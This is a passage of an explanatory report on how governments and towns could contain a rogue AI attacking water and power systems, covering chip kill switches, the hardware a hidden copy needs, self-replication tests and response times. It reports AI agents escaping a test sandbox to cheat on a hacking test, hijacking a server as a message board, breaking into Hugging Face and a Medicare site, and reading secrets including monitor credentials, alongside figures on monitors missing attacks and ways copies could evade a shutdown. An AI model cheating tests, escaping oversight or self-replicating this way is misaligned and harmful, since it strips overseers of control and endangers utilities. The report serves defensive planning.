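A narrower way to stop the computing would be to disable the chips themselves. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid operating licence, which someone would have to renew. The authorities could then turn off particular chips without sending anyone to the building or cutting its power, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes.

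This would get around the data centre's batteries and generators, because an unlicensed chip wouldn't run however much electricity it had. It also wouldn't disrupt the water works next door. But how quickly it worked would depend on how long each licence lasted. If licences ran for 30 days and chips renewed them at different times, half the chips would still be running 15 days after the authorities stopped renewing them. With one-day licences, all the chips would stop within a day.

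Short licences would also create risks. If chips had to renew their licences over the internet, cutting the internet would eventually stop every licensed chip, including those running a trusted AI model that helped utilities with repairs. An attacker could cause the same damage by disabling the licensing service. An AI that broke into the service might renew its own licences or cancel those of the people hunting it. A separate approval process for chips that support essential services would help, though every exception would give the AI another target.

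Nobody could rely on such chips today. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but the Center for a New American Security says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Barnett and colleagues put hardware-based controls on AI chips in their lowest readiness class, which covers technology that has no working prototypes or is still partly undefined. Both descriptions can be true because existing chips can check some kinds of permission, but a lock that could withstand a determined AI is much harder to make.

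Licensing would also not affect chips that people already own. Suppose the world's AI compute grows tenfold in two years, as in the forecast mentioned earlier, and every chip added in that time has a secure licence lock. If nobody retired an old chip, the unlocked ones would still provide a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end. That is as much as the whole world had two years earlier, and probably far more than a rogue AI would need to keep attacking towns.

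Chips from countries outside the scheme would stay unlocked for longer. Axios notes that countries would have to coordinate to get the locks into all cutting-edge chips. China has its own chip industry, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia running on Huawei's own chips has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The locks also would not affect personal computers or inactive copies of the AI on ordinary disks. Licensed chips might one day let a government stop the largest AI sites quickly without cutting the towns' power and networks, but people would still have to find the machine if a copy had already moved to unlicensed hardware.

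## Whether copies of the AI would survive the cut

Cutting off a building stops what is running inside it, but a rogue AI that had prepared for this might have copies elsewhere. A copy might be only a file on a disk, or be running slowly on a few cheap machines. It might also have enough chips to run thousands of agents on separate tasks and keep attacking utilities across a country. A cut could stop the attack but miss a stored copy, because storing a file takes far less hardware than running those agents.

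### The hardware for one copy

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, a tenth the size of the earlier example, take up about 1 terabyte at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter. A portable drive can hold that much, and a 100-megabit-per-second connection can copy it in about 22 hours. The stored file can't do anything until a person or another running program loads it.

To run at full speed, the model has to fit into the fast memory of its chips. Fourteen chips with 80 gigabytes each would hold the weights and leave about 120 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. In practice that means two eight-chip servers. They would draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as three home chargers for electric cars, and nobody would notice that from outside the building. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rental price of two such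 chips at $5 to $8 an hour, so 16 would cost $40 to $64 an hour.

A copy could also run on an ordinary desktop computer by reading its weights from the drive as it needed them. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters to produce each token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. If the AI uses 32 billion parameters per token, stored at one byte each, and the drive delivers 5 gigabytes a second, each token takes about six seconds, so the copy could produce about 10,000 words a day. A copy this slow could hardly keep up with defenders responding to it, but it might rent a server or find a pump controller that still had its factory password.

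### Thousands of agents at once

An attack on a whole country would probably need many agents. One loaded copy of the weights can serve many agents at once, but each agent also needs some working memory. The two servers have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, which leaves 280 after the weights are loaded. If each agent takes up 7 gigabytes, the servers can run 40 agents.

At that rate, 5,000 agents would need 250 servers with 2,000 chips in total, drawing about 2.5 megawatts. Eighteen pairs of servers could run 700 agents, about as many as joined the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The 7-gigabyte figure is an assumption, and agents that kept long records of their work might need several times more. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need roughly ten times as much hardware.

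Even so, 2.5 megawatts is only about 0.2 per cent of the power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, which by the same arithmetic could run about 2.5 million agents.

| State of the AI | Hardware | What it could do | Effect of losing the large data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored file | One 1-terabyte drive | Nothing until someone or something loads it | None if the drive is elsewhere |
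| Slow copy | A desktop computer with a fast drive | About 10,000 words a day | None |
| One copy at full speed | 2 servers, 20 kilowatts | About 40 agents | None if the servers are elsewhere |
| Attack on many utilities | 250 servers, 2.5 megawatts | About 5,000 agents | The AI would have to use smaller sites |
| Attack on a much larger scale | 125,000 servers, 1,250 megawatts | About 2.5 million agents | Probably stops it |

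Losing the large data centres would therefore stop the AI from running millions of agents. It would probably also stop the AI from training a more capable successor, which takes many chips with fast connections between them. But enough compute would remain for several thousand agents. If the 56 per cent of AI compute outside Epoch AI's tracked sites is about as efficient as those sites, it uses nearly 20 gigawatts, and the 2.5 megawatts needed for several thousand agents is less than 0.02 per cent of that.

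The AI would still have to get those chips, most of which already have paying users. At the rental prices above, 2,000 chips would cost $120,000 to $192,000 a day. A rental company would probably notice a new customer of that size in the middle of a national emergency, though the AI could spread the work over many small accounts. Only tens of kilobytes pass between servers for each token, so the two servers in a pair could be in different cities, though they would run more slowly.

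A rogue AI therefore faces a trade-off between scale and secrecy, because every extra agent uses money, electricity and network traffic that investigators could find. A cut that covered the large data centres and the bigger rental companies might reduce the AI to a few hundred agents, or none, even if nobody found its last copy. That would greatly reduce the number of towns under attack at once, but it wouldn't protect a town whose controls were so exposed that a handful of agents could get in.

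### Tests of self-replication

All of this assumes that an AI can install itself on hardware it wasn't given. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills involved, such as passing the identity checks of financial services and buying compute from a cloud company. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 such evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

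The institute nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions at that time. They did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. A copy would have to stay on its new machine to outlast a cut. *RepliBench*, the paper that introduced the tests, had found the same weakness in slightly older models, which struggled to set up agents that would keep running.

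A model that does well on separate tasks may also fail when it has to do them in sequence. If it has an 80 per cent chance of completing each of ten steps, its chance of completing all ten is about 11 per cent. UK AISI uses the tests mainly to show what models can't do, and doesn't claim that a model passing every task could replicate. Even a capable AI might not try. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

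In May 2026 Air and colleagues, who work with the AI safety group Palisade Research, published tests in which they instructed models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy an AI and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. Several models that anyone can download did all of this with their own weights in a minority of attempts. In one run, a chain of copies spread from the first machine to three more, across three continents, in under three hours, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

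The leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, improved very quickly. One family went from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding between releases nine months apart. But these models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a downloadable model instead. The tests show that a closed model can install an AI on another machine, but not whether it could first steal its own weights from its developer.

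Air and colleagues acknowledge that they made the break-ins easy. Each server had one simple weakness and none of the usual defences, and the researchers told the models which machine to attack. On the open internet, an AI would have to find a machine that it could reach and break into, with chips powerful enough to run it. The researchers think finding one would probably be the main bottleneck, because few servers have such chips.

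Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, raises another objection in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*: an intruder who sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable. Copying a trillion-parameter model would mean sending ten times as much. Air and colleagues reply in effect that companies running AI servers move files this large all the time. Both points seem right, but for different places. A water utility ought to notice a terabyte entering or leaving its offices, while a business that rents out AI chips might not.

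Air and colleagues measured what models can do when told to replicate, and the UK institute's figures also measure ability. The evidence therefore supports planning for a rogue AI that has copied itself to some other AI servers. It gives much less support to the scenario that Palisade's director Jeffrey Ladish described in Futurism, in which the AI has copied itself to thousands of computers around the world.

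### Copies on household devices

If AI servers are scarce and fairly well guarded, a rogue AI might turn to cheap devices that nobody guards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published experiments on this in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that Anthropic's researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, so each held a slice. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 25,000 words a day.

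In a separate test, the researchers used eight simulated devices with an entry point that needed no password. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials. According to Tom's Hardware, it installed a much smaller model on each device rather than copying itself, and ran on a separate server throughout because the devices couldn't hold it. No other downloadable model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

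So a downloadable model that could spread needed nearly as much hardware as the trillion-parameter example, while models small enough to run on television boxes couldn't yet spread reliably. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic said that small models would be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

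Some security experts think Anthropic is overstating the danger. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the work had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Anthropic has an interest here, since it sells closed models that compete with downloadable ones. But it disclosed the main weakness of its test. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes its researchers as saying the missing password makes their result an upper limit on real-world success.

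Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has long studied botnets (networks of hijacked devices), said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Anthropic hadn't convincingly shown an AI adapting itself to unfamiliar devices. He still expects self-replicating models to appear. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, would have guessed summer 2027 as the time to start worrying. The critics in Engadget disagree with Anthropic more about the timing and consequences of self-replicating models than about whether they will appear.

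For a town on manual fallbacks, the consequences depend mostly on how much compute such a botnet would have. Kimwolf, a botnet that predates this research, infected more than two million devices, most of them television boxes. Volny.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports Anthropic's estimate that a botnet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of the model, with at most the combined compute of about 40 H100 chips, the number in five servers. The AI could be present in two million homes, with no central off switch, and still have far less compute than an attack by thousands of capable agents would need.

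The botnet would also take a long time to grow. Volny.cz reports that the larger of two models needed 71 to 150 hours just to set up a working copy. If every copy produced one more in that time, going from one copy to 133,000 would take 17 doublings, or about 50 to 106 days. Finding and breaking into the devices would add to this. A rogue AI that started building its botnet only when the authorities cut its power might not finish within Australia's three-month target for isolation, but one that started months before the attack would have it ready.

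The greater danger is that a weak copy could get back onto better hardware. Anthropic suggested that such copies might target the processors in data centres, though dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the company's experiments didn't demonstrate this. If this is possible, then before switching the data centres back on after a cut, the authorities would have to make sure that a copy on somebody's television couldn't get in.

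Some agents would need to copy far less data than a model's weights. An essay on the Alignment Forum, *personality self replicators*, considers agents built with tools such as OpenClaw, which get their character and aims from text files of around 50 kilobytes. These files are about 20 million times smaller than the weights of a trillion-parameter model, so moving them would not be noticeable. The agent works by sending requests to a model that a company runs. If that company cuts it off, the agent stops, but its files could direct another company's model or a downloadable one. Such an agent might survive the loss of any particular data centre, but it would be only as capable as the models it could still reach.

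### What human hackers have managed

Nobody has had to find and remove copies of a rogue AI, but governments have a lot of experience with human intruders who hide or come back. In February 2024, CISA and other American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included organisations in communications, energy, transport and water. In 2023 the group spent more than 300 days in the network of a small public power and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, until the FBI alerted the utility.

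Volt Typhoon was hard to find partly because it installed very little. It used stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on its victims' computers. An AI could prepare for an attack in the same way, leaving behind only a list of working passwords and no copy of itself. Switching off the servers it ran on wouldn't cancel those passwords, and any surviving copy that had the list could use them. A utility would have to replace its passwords and check its remote connections even if it was confident that the AI had never copied any weights onto its machines.

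Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to spread other malware, shows that software can return after a successful cut. It infected more than 1.6 million computers. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized control of its servers, and that April they used them to delete the malware from infected machines. By November Emotet was active again, in a new version that arrived on computers that TrickBot, a separate criminal botnet, had already infected. The police had removed the copies very thoroughly, but they could not reach some of the people behind Emotet or its source code.

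The cases described earlier suggest that most towns could restore their controls within ten months, the length of Emotet's absence. Emotet's return is therefore a stronger reason to stay ready for a second attack than to run the pumps by hand all year.

These comparisons are weak in one important respect, because ordinary malware needs almost no compute. It is often smaller than a megabyte, about a million times smaller than the trillion-parameter model, and it runs unnoticed on almost any computer. The people who control it do the difficult thinking, and police can't stop that by cutting the power. An AI needs compute to think. If a rogue AI lost its servers, its copies would stop working, except perhaps for a few that could run very slowly.

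The comparison holds better for small models on household devices, where past cleanups are fairly encouraging. The Mirai botnet took over cameras and routers in 2016. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that when internet providers quarantined customers with infected devices, 92 per cent of infections were cleared within 14 days, against 74 per cent where customers got no notice. Even without notice, the rate was high because Mirai was held only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it. An AI that saved its weights to storage could survive a restart.

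If a quarantine did just as well against an AI botnet the size of Kimwolf, about 160,000 devices would remain infected. They could run some 10,700 copies of the model, but their combined computing power would equal only about three H100 chips. The clean-up would have failed badly at eliminating copies but done well at limiting what the AI could do to a country's water supply, provided that the remaining copies couldn't multiply again faster than the providers removed them.

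### When anyone can download the model

A search for surviving copies makes sense only if the authorities could in principle find them all. If the rogue AI was a model with public weights, they couldn't, so no cut would eradicate it. People all over the world would already have the file on their own disks for ordinary reasons, and many of them would be in countries that didn't help with the search.

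An AI whose weights are public also wouldn't need to copy them from the machine it was running on. In some of the runs by Air and colleagues, the model downloaded the weights to the new machine from a public website instead, although nobody had suggested this. Taking down the website would help a little, but other people could upload the file again.

UK AISI points out that developers can't patch flaws in a public model either, because they no longer host the weights, and that users can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Barnett and colleagues conclude that most plans for halting dangerous AI depend on restricting public releases, because the spread of models "could make control of models impossible". They see no technical obstacle to such restrictions, but restrictions can't recall files that people already have. Models that run only on particular hardware would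 be less useful to a thief, but Barnett and colleagues put that idea in their lowest readiness class.

However, a model file that could run again would not necessarily attack. If training had given the model its dangerous aims, any downloaded copy might behave the same way in similar circumstances. If the aims came from instructions, or from records the agents had built up while running, the file alone would be much like any other capable model. It could still help someone who wanted to start a second attack. Scientific American describes a prototype worm that researchers built around a freely downloadable model and tested only in an isolated virtual environment.

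If the model's weights are public, defenders can download it too. Engineers could run it against a copy of a water plant's controls, see how it tried to get in, and fix the weaknesses it found before reconnecting the real plant. With a stolen closed model, they would need the developer's cooperation to do this. Public weights also don't change how much hardware an attack needs. A trillion-parameter model still needs 250 servers to run 5,000 agents, so a cut could reduce the attack even though it could not eliminate the AI.

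If the rogue AI is a closed model whose weights never left the developer, the authorities might be able to delete every copy. But someone may soon release a public model that can do the same things. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and most of the leading Chinese models have public weights. In October 2025, it estimated that open models in general trailed the frontier by about three months. Both figures are averages for general ability, so the gap could be longer or shorter for hacking. In Air and colleagues' replication tests, one small downloadable model did as well as a closed model released in March 2026.

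A government that eradicated a closed rogue AI could therefore expect only months before anyone could download a comparable model. That gap starts when the closed model is released, so if the attack came two months later, a three-month gap would leave only one month. The towns in the earlier example, which needed 54 days to return to normal service, would still be rebuilding when the public model appeared. With a seven-month gap, they would finish about three months before it appeared. In either case, they would need controls that could withstand an AI of that ability, because deleting the first one would no longer keep them safe.

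## How quickly people could detect the AI, agree and act

The sooner the authorities cut off a rogue AI, the fewer copies it will have made and the sooner towns can safely start to rebuild. People would notice an attack on water and power within hours. They could take much longer to work out that an AI was behind it, agree on a response and get instructions to the people who would carry it out. Officials have rehearsed such decisions in exercises. Two AI incidents in 2026 are better evidence of how long companies and governments take in practice, although neither disrupted water or power.

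### How officials responded in exercises

Players in RAND's rogue AI exercises had two hours and no preparation. Smith and colleagues held the four sessions over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, someone had attacked vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. By the second turn, a week later in game time, the AI agents behind the attack were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents had no known motive and didn't communicate with anyone. The researchers chose the one-week interval and could have made it a day or a month instead.

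Current and former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places, 11 of them in the last session. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

The players' preferred responses depended on who was to blame, and they conflicted most over China. If China was behind the attack, the players would have treated it as an act of war and tried to head off Chinese moves around Taiwan. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. Against a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government that had mobilised against China could hardly ask for its help later the same day. A rogue AI that understood this might gain days or weeks by leaving evidence that pointed to Beijing.

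The players also looked for steps that would be right whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. If a government took these steps on the first day, slow attribution would delay only the rest of its response. Of these steps, isolating the right data centres could shorten a rogue AI's attack the most, but officials would still need some idea of which ones to suspect and the legal power to disconnect them.

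They would also need to know which essential services to take offline before the AI reached them. The players wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug but didn't have one, so they started from the 16 sectors that the Department of Homeland Security counts as critical, such as water and energy. These sectors are too broad to help much in choosing among, for example, about 50,000 community water systems. The players doubted that the government could coordinate a shutdown on that scale.

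A town could isolate its own controls without waiting for such a list, as Plymouth did. But if the national government then took weeks to decide what to do about the AI, the town would be running on its fallbacks throughout.

European officials had similar trouble deciding what they were dealing with. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each playing Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model funded by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model with public weights and few safeguards appeared, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one developer.

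The officials had no agreed point at which a series of cyberattacks became a national crisis, and they spent time debating this instead of responding. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help during the crisis.

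Those exercises dealt with criminals misusing an AI. A rogue AI would raise other problems, but the lack of a threshold would cause delay in both cases. Governments could agree on one in advance, and it would save the most time if it was based on events that people can confirm quickly. For example, officials could confirm by telephone or radio that water utilities in three states had lost control of their pumps on the same night, which would be easier than confirming that an AI had escaped human control.

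None of these exercises shows how many days a real government would need. The American players knew their exercise would end after two hours, and none of them risked losing their job by disconnecting the wrong data centre.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on a very difficult hacking test by finding the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had seen signs of trouble in late May, about six weeks earlier. Agents had turned a server that supplied them with software into a message board, and some were reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a later security incident on the same server didn't know about the message board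 or why it mattered.

OpenAI had other chances to stop the agents. According to the technical report OpenAI published alongside this account, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and saw that the agents were passing messages through the server, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server, staff took it offline and closed the routes they knew about. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and about 47 hours later the agents were on the internet again.

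OpenAI now concedes that some of the early warning signs could have led it to respond sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 20 July, while investigating a new alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

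Hugging Face defended itself without knowing who the attacker was. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Braham also restarted its water plant without knowing who had stopped it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept running after it shut them out. They turned to OpenAI's own research systems, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a group of its servers. A town that removed a rogue AI from its systems would likewise still need someone to stop it where it was running.

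The final alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything running that family of models. On 29 July it found and shut down one more, little-used version.

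This was probably much easier than stopping a rogue AI that had spread. OpenAI was running the models in its own research systems, needed nobody's permission to stop them, and had detailed records of what the agents had done. The invented example in earlier sections allowed ten days to recognise the AI and agree to act, then two days for the cuts. At Hugging Face, recognition took nearly that long, and finding the last running version took another nine days. OpenAI might have moved faster if towns had been without water, or slower if a national emergency had cut off its staff's own power and telephones.

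### Twelve weeks to report a break-in

An Australian case from the same summer took far longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and read files that weren't public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called the break-in possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

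The agent broke in early on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which used emails and text messages that the government released to parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August. A review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" had uncovered it. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that the agency responsible for Medicare uses for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and its National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

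Both sides admitted mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's procedures had fallen short. The Australian minister responsible for public services said staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Hoaxes would be an even bigger problem during a rogue AI attack, when many people would be reporting suspicious computers.

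| | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Did the victim notice the attack itself? | Yes, and ended it two days later | No |
| From the first break-in until OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 9 days | Up to 8 weeks |
| From then until OpenAI told the victim | Same day | At least 4 weeks |
| From then until the victim read the message | Same day | Almost 36 hours |

The Hugging Face case is probably the better guide to how people would respond to an attack on essential services, because Hugging Face knew that something was wrong. In the Australian case, the website kept working, so nobody had a reason to hurry. A water manager whose pumps had stopped wouldn't wait for someone outside to alert them before responding.

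The Australian case is better evidence of how long an AI could prepare undetected. If an agent can enter a government server and go unnoticed for 12 weeks, a rogue AI might collect passwords from hundreds of utilities before it attacked any of them. The utilities would then have more to check before they could trust their systems again.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI uses automated monitors to check the reasoning that many AI models write out before they act for signs of danger. The monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke in. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the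 page.

If the alert at 12:03 on 19 July had triggered such a rule immediately, staff would have paused the agents by 12:33, about two hours before the agents actually read the 956 secrets.

This account comes from the company, which has an obvious interest in showing that it has fixed the problem. The company also improved its monitoring using what it learned from investigating the attack, so the monitoring should do well against a repeat of it but may do worse on the next attack.

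The alert of 27 June suggests why the rule might still help. Staff understood roughly what the agents were doing and decided that it didn't matter. Under the new rule, they would have had to decide whether the alert was false. Since it was true, they would have had to pause the test, but only if someone had classed the alert as severe, which is the kind of judgement they got wrong the first time.

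The 30 minutes start only if Anthropic's monitors catch the attack, and the company has published less favorable figures on how often they do. Axios reports that Anthropic tried the monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten tries and caught only eight every time. The evaluation group METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

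Monitoring also works only where the developer runs the AI. OpenAI would get no alert from a stolen copy on a rented server in another country, or from a public model on somebody's own machines. The rule could do a lot to stop an AI from escaping, but once copies are running elsewhere, it does little to shorten the time a town has to hold out.

A government could adopt a similar rule for data centres, but false alarms would be far more disruptive. If one severe alert came in every week and one in 50 was real, there would be about one real emergency and 51 false alarms a year. An AI company can probably put up with pausing a test that often, but a country could hardly switch off a large data centre as many times, particularly if hospitals used it. Officials would therefore want stronger evidence, which would take longer to get.

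### Reaching people when the networks are down

Even after officials had agreed what to do, they would have to tell thousands of people, and an attack on communications could make that the slowest part of the response. In one run of RAND's exercise, players pointed out that by the second turn the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telephone and internet equipment. They wanted another way to communicate that they could trust.

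Rogers, one of Canada's biggest telephone and internet companies, lost its own communications by accident on 8 July 2022. During an upgrade, its staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core of the network, and the core equipment crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, most of them for about a day.

According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecoms regulator, Rogers staff depended on the company's own mobile and internet services to talk to one another. When the network crashed, the company had to send SIM cards from rival networks to its remote sites. Engineers couldn't log in to the failed equipment remotely, because the system for managing the network ran over that same network. Staff had to travel to the equipment, and finding the cause took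 about 14 hours.

The longer version of the review, which the CRTC published, shows how slowly the news spread. Rogers told the companies that handle emergency calls after nearly four hours, and told its customers on Twitter about 15 minutes after that. It told the regulator more than six and a half hours after the mistake. Many customers couldn't call for an ambulance on a rival network, because Rogers' masts were still transmitting and their phones stayed connected to them instead of looking for another network.

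Rogers was fixing its own mistake, nobody was working against it, and rival networks still worked. If a rogue AI had attacked every network, or a government had shut down the internet to stop the AI, other companies' SIM cards would have been useless. Rogers has since given its emergency staff backup connections from other providers, which solves the problem it had in 2022 but would not be enough if every provider were attacked.

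In a blackout, the batteries at mobile masts typically last two to eight hours, and only some sites have generators. After Hurricane Katrina, American regulators tried to require eight hours of backup at most masts, but the rule never took effect. California requires 72 hours in areas at high risk of wildfire. Operators can make batteries last longer by turning off fast data and keeping only calls and texts. But a mast with power is little use if the core network behind it has failed, as happened to Rogers' customers.

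Governments run services that give some callers priority when phone networks are overloaded but still working. In the United States, officials and essential workers, including utility staff, can sign up for one service for landline calls and another for mobile calls. Britain has a similar scheme for mobiles. A water manager might get through to a chemical supplier this way when most people couldn't, but not once the network had stopped carrying calls.

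Radio would still work. Two handheld radios can reach each other directly over a few kilometres, which might be enough for a crew in a small town. Police forces and many utilities have larger radio systems with their own masts and generators, although some link those masts through computer networks that an AI might attack. Shortwave radio can cross a continent without masts. CISA coordinates SHARES, a group of shortwave stations that government bodies and companies run for emergencies, and amateur radio operators often help. Satellite phones are another option, but most calls pass through a ground station that an attack could disable.

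The main drawback of voice radio is that it is slow. Suppose a state emergency office has to speak to 1,000 water utilities on one channel, for three minutes each. That would take 50 hours, or five hours with ten channels. The office could broadcast the same instruction to all of them in a minute, but it wouldn't know which utilities had heard it.

Utilities would also need to know that the voice on the radio belonged to a real official. An AI that could imitate a state official might tell towns that the emergency was over and they could reconnect. A list of code words on paper would make this deception much harder. The list would cost almost nothing, but someone would have to deliver it before the attack.

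### When the AI is in another country

A government that knew where a rogue AI was running might still be unable to stop it, because the computers could be abroad. In the Medicare case, the Australian government could have blocked the agent's connections to government servers, but only people with access to OpenAI's systems could have stopped the agent itself. Although OpenAI wanted to cooperate, it took weeks to send an email. A company or government that didn't want to cooperate could take much longer.

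Players in all four of Smith and colleagues' sessions thought international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI. They wanted both sides to set up a back channel to Beijing and get used to it before any crisis. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents.

The channel could shorten the argument over who was to blame. If Chinese engineers could show that the same agents were shutting down waterworks in Shanghai, the Americans would have good reason to stop preparing for war and start working with China. A denial alone would prove little, since China would presumably deny an attack whether or not it was guilty. The two governments would have to agree beforehand what kind of evidence they would share, because neither would want to reveal weaknesses in its own infrastructure.

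Governments would also have to answer each other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel that works in ordinary times may fail in the crisis it was built for. The channel would also need its own connection, since an attack or an emergency shutdown might disable the public networks.

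China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI security incidents among the risks that officials have to prepare for. The same plan covers disasters such as floods and epidemics, so Chinese officials may lose less time arguing about who is in charge. It doesn't show how quickly they would recognise a rogue AI, or whether they would tell anyone abroad.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments in general adopt a shared definition of loss of control and shared criteria for detecting it. They also want developers to set clear rules for raising the alarm and to practise using them. They suggest that governments track computing resources, protect employees who report dangers, and consider making companies report incidents. They also call for closer coordination between countries.

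Mandatory reporting would have shortened only part of the delay in the Australian case. If OpenAI had been obliged to tell victims within 72 hours of recording a break-in, Australia would have heard more than three weeks earlier. But OpenAI couldn't have reported the break-in before finding it, and finding it may have taken twice as long as the delay in reporting it. A duty to report also helps only if someone reads the message. An emergency number staffed day and night would have saved most of the 36 hours that the email sat unread.

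The European exercises suggest that governments should settle such arrangements before an attack, because there would be no time to negotiate them during one. For example, countries could agree to isolate a data centre for 48 hours at another member's request while experts examined the evidence. If the request turned out to be a false alarm, the data centre would lose two days of computing. Some governments would refuse to give others that much influence over their data centres, and a rogue AI would have good reason to move to the countries that stayed out.

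If one of those countries refused to act, other governments could try to cut its connections to the rest of the world, but the AI would have several ways around a partial cut, through cables and satellites. Towns elsewhere would have to keep their rebuilt controls off outside networks until that country agreed to act or they were confident that the AI could no longer get in.

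## How long recovery takes and what total holding time follows

Manual fallbacks have to keep working after a rogue AI is shut down, because any controllers it altered stay altered until someone repairs or replaces them. One changed line in a pump's program could double the chlorine dose a month later, and the operators couldn't tell by looking at the pump.

An engineer checks a controller by comparing its program with a copy from before the AI got in. If the AI entered three months before it attacked, last week's backup may contain its changes. CISA tells operators to keep up-to-date backups and rehearse restoring from them, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches 'CI Fortify' to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict*. They would also need to keep some old backups to recover from an AI that had prepared for months. An old copy will often work, because the program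 that fills a water tower may not change for years. The controller's built-in software is harder to check, since a tampered device can report a false version number, and replacing the device may be the only safe option. In Ukraine, the power distributors needed almost a year to get their automation back.

### Restarting a grid from nothing

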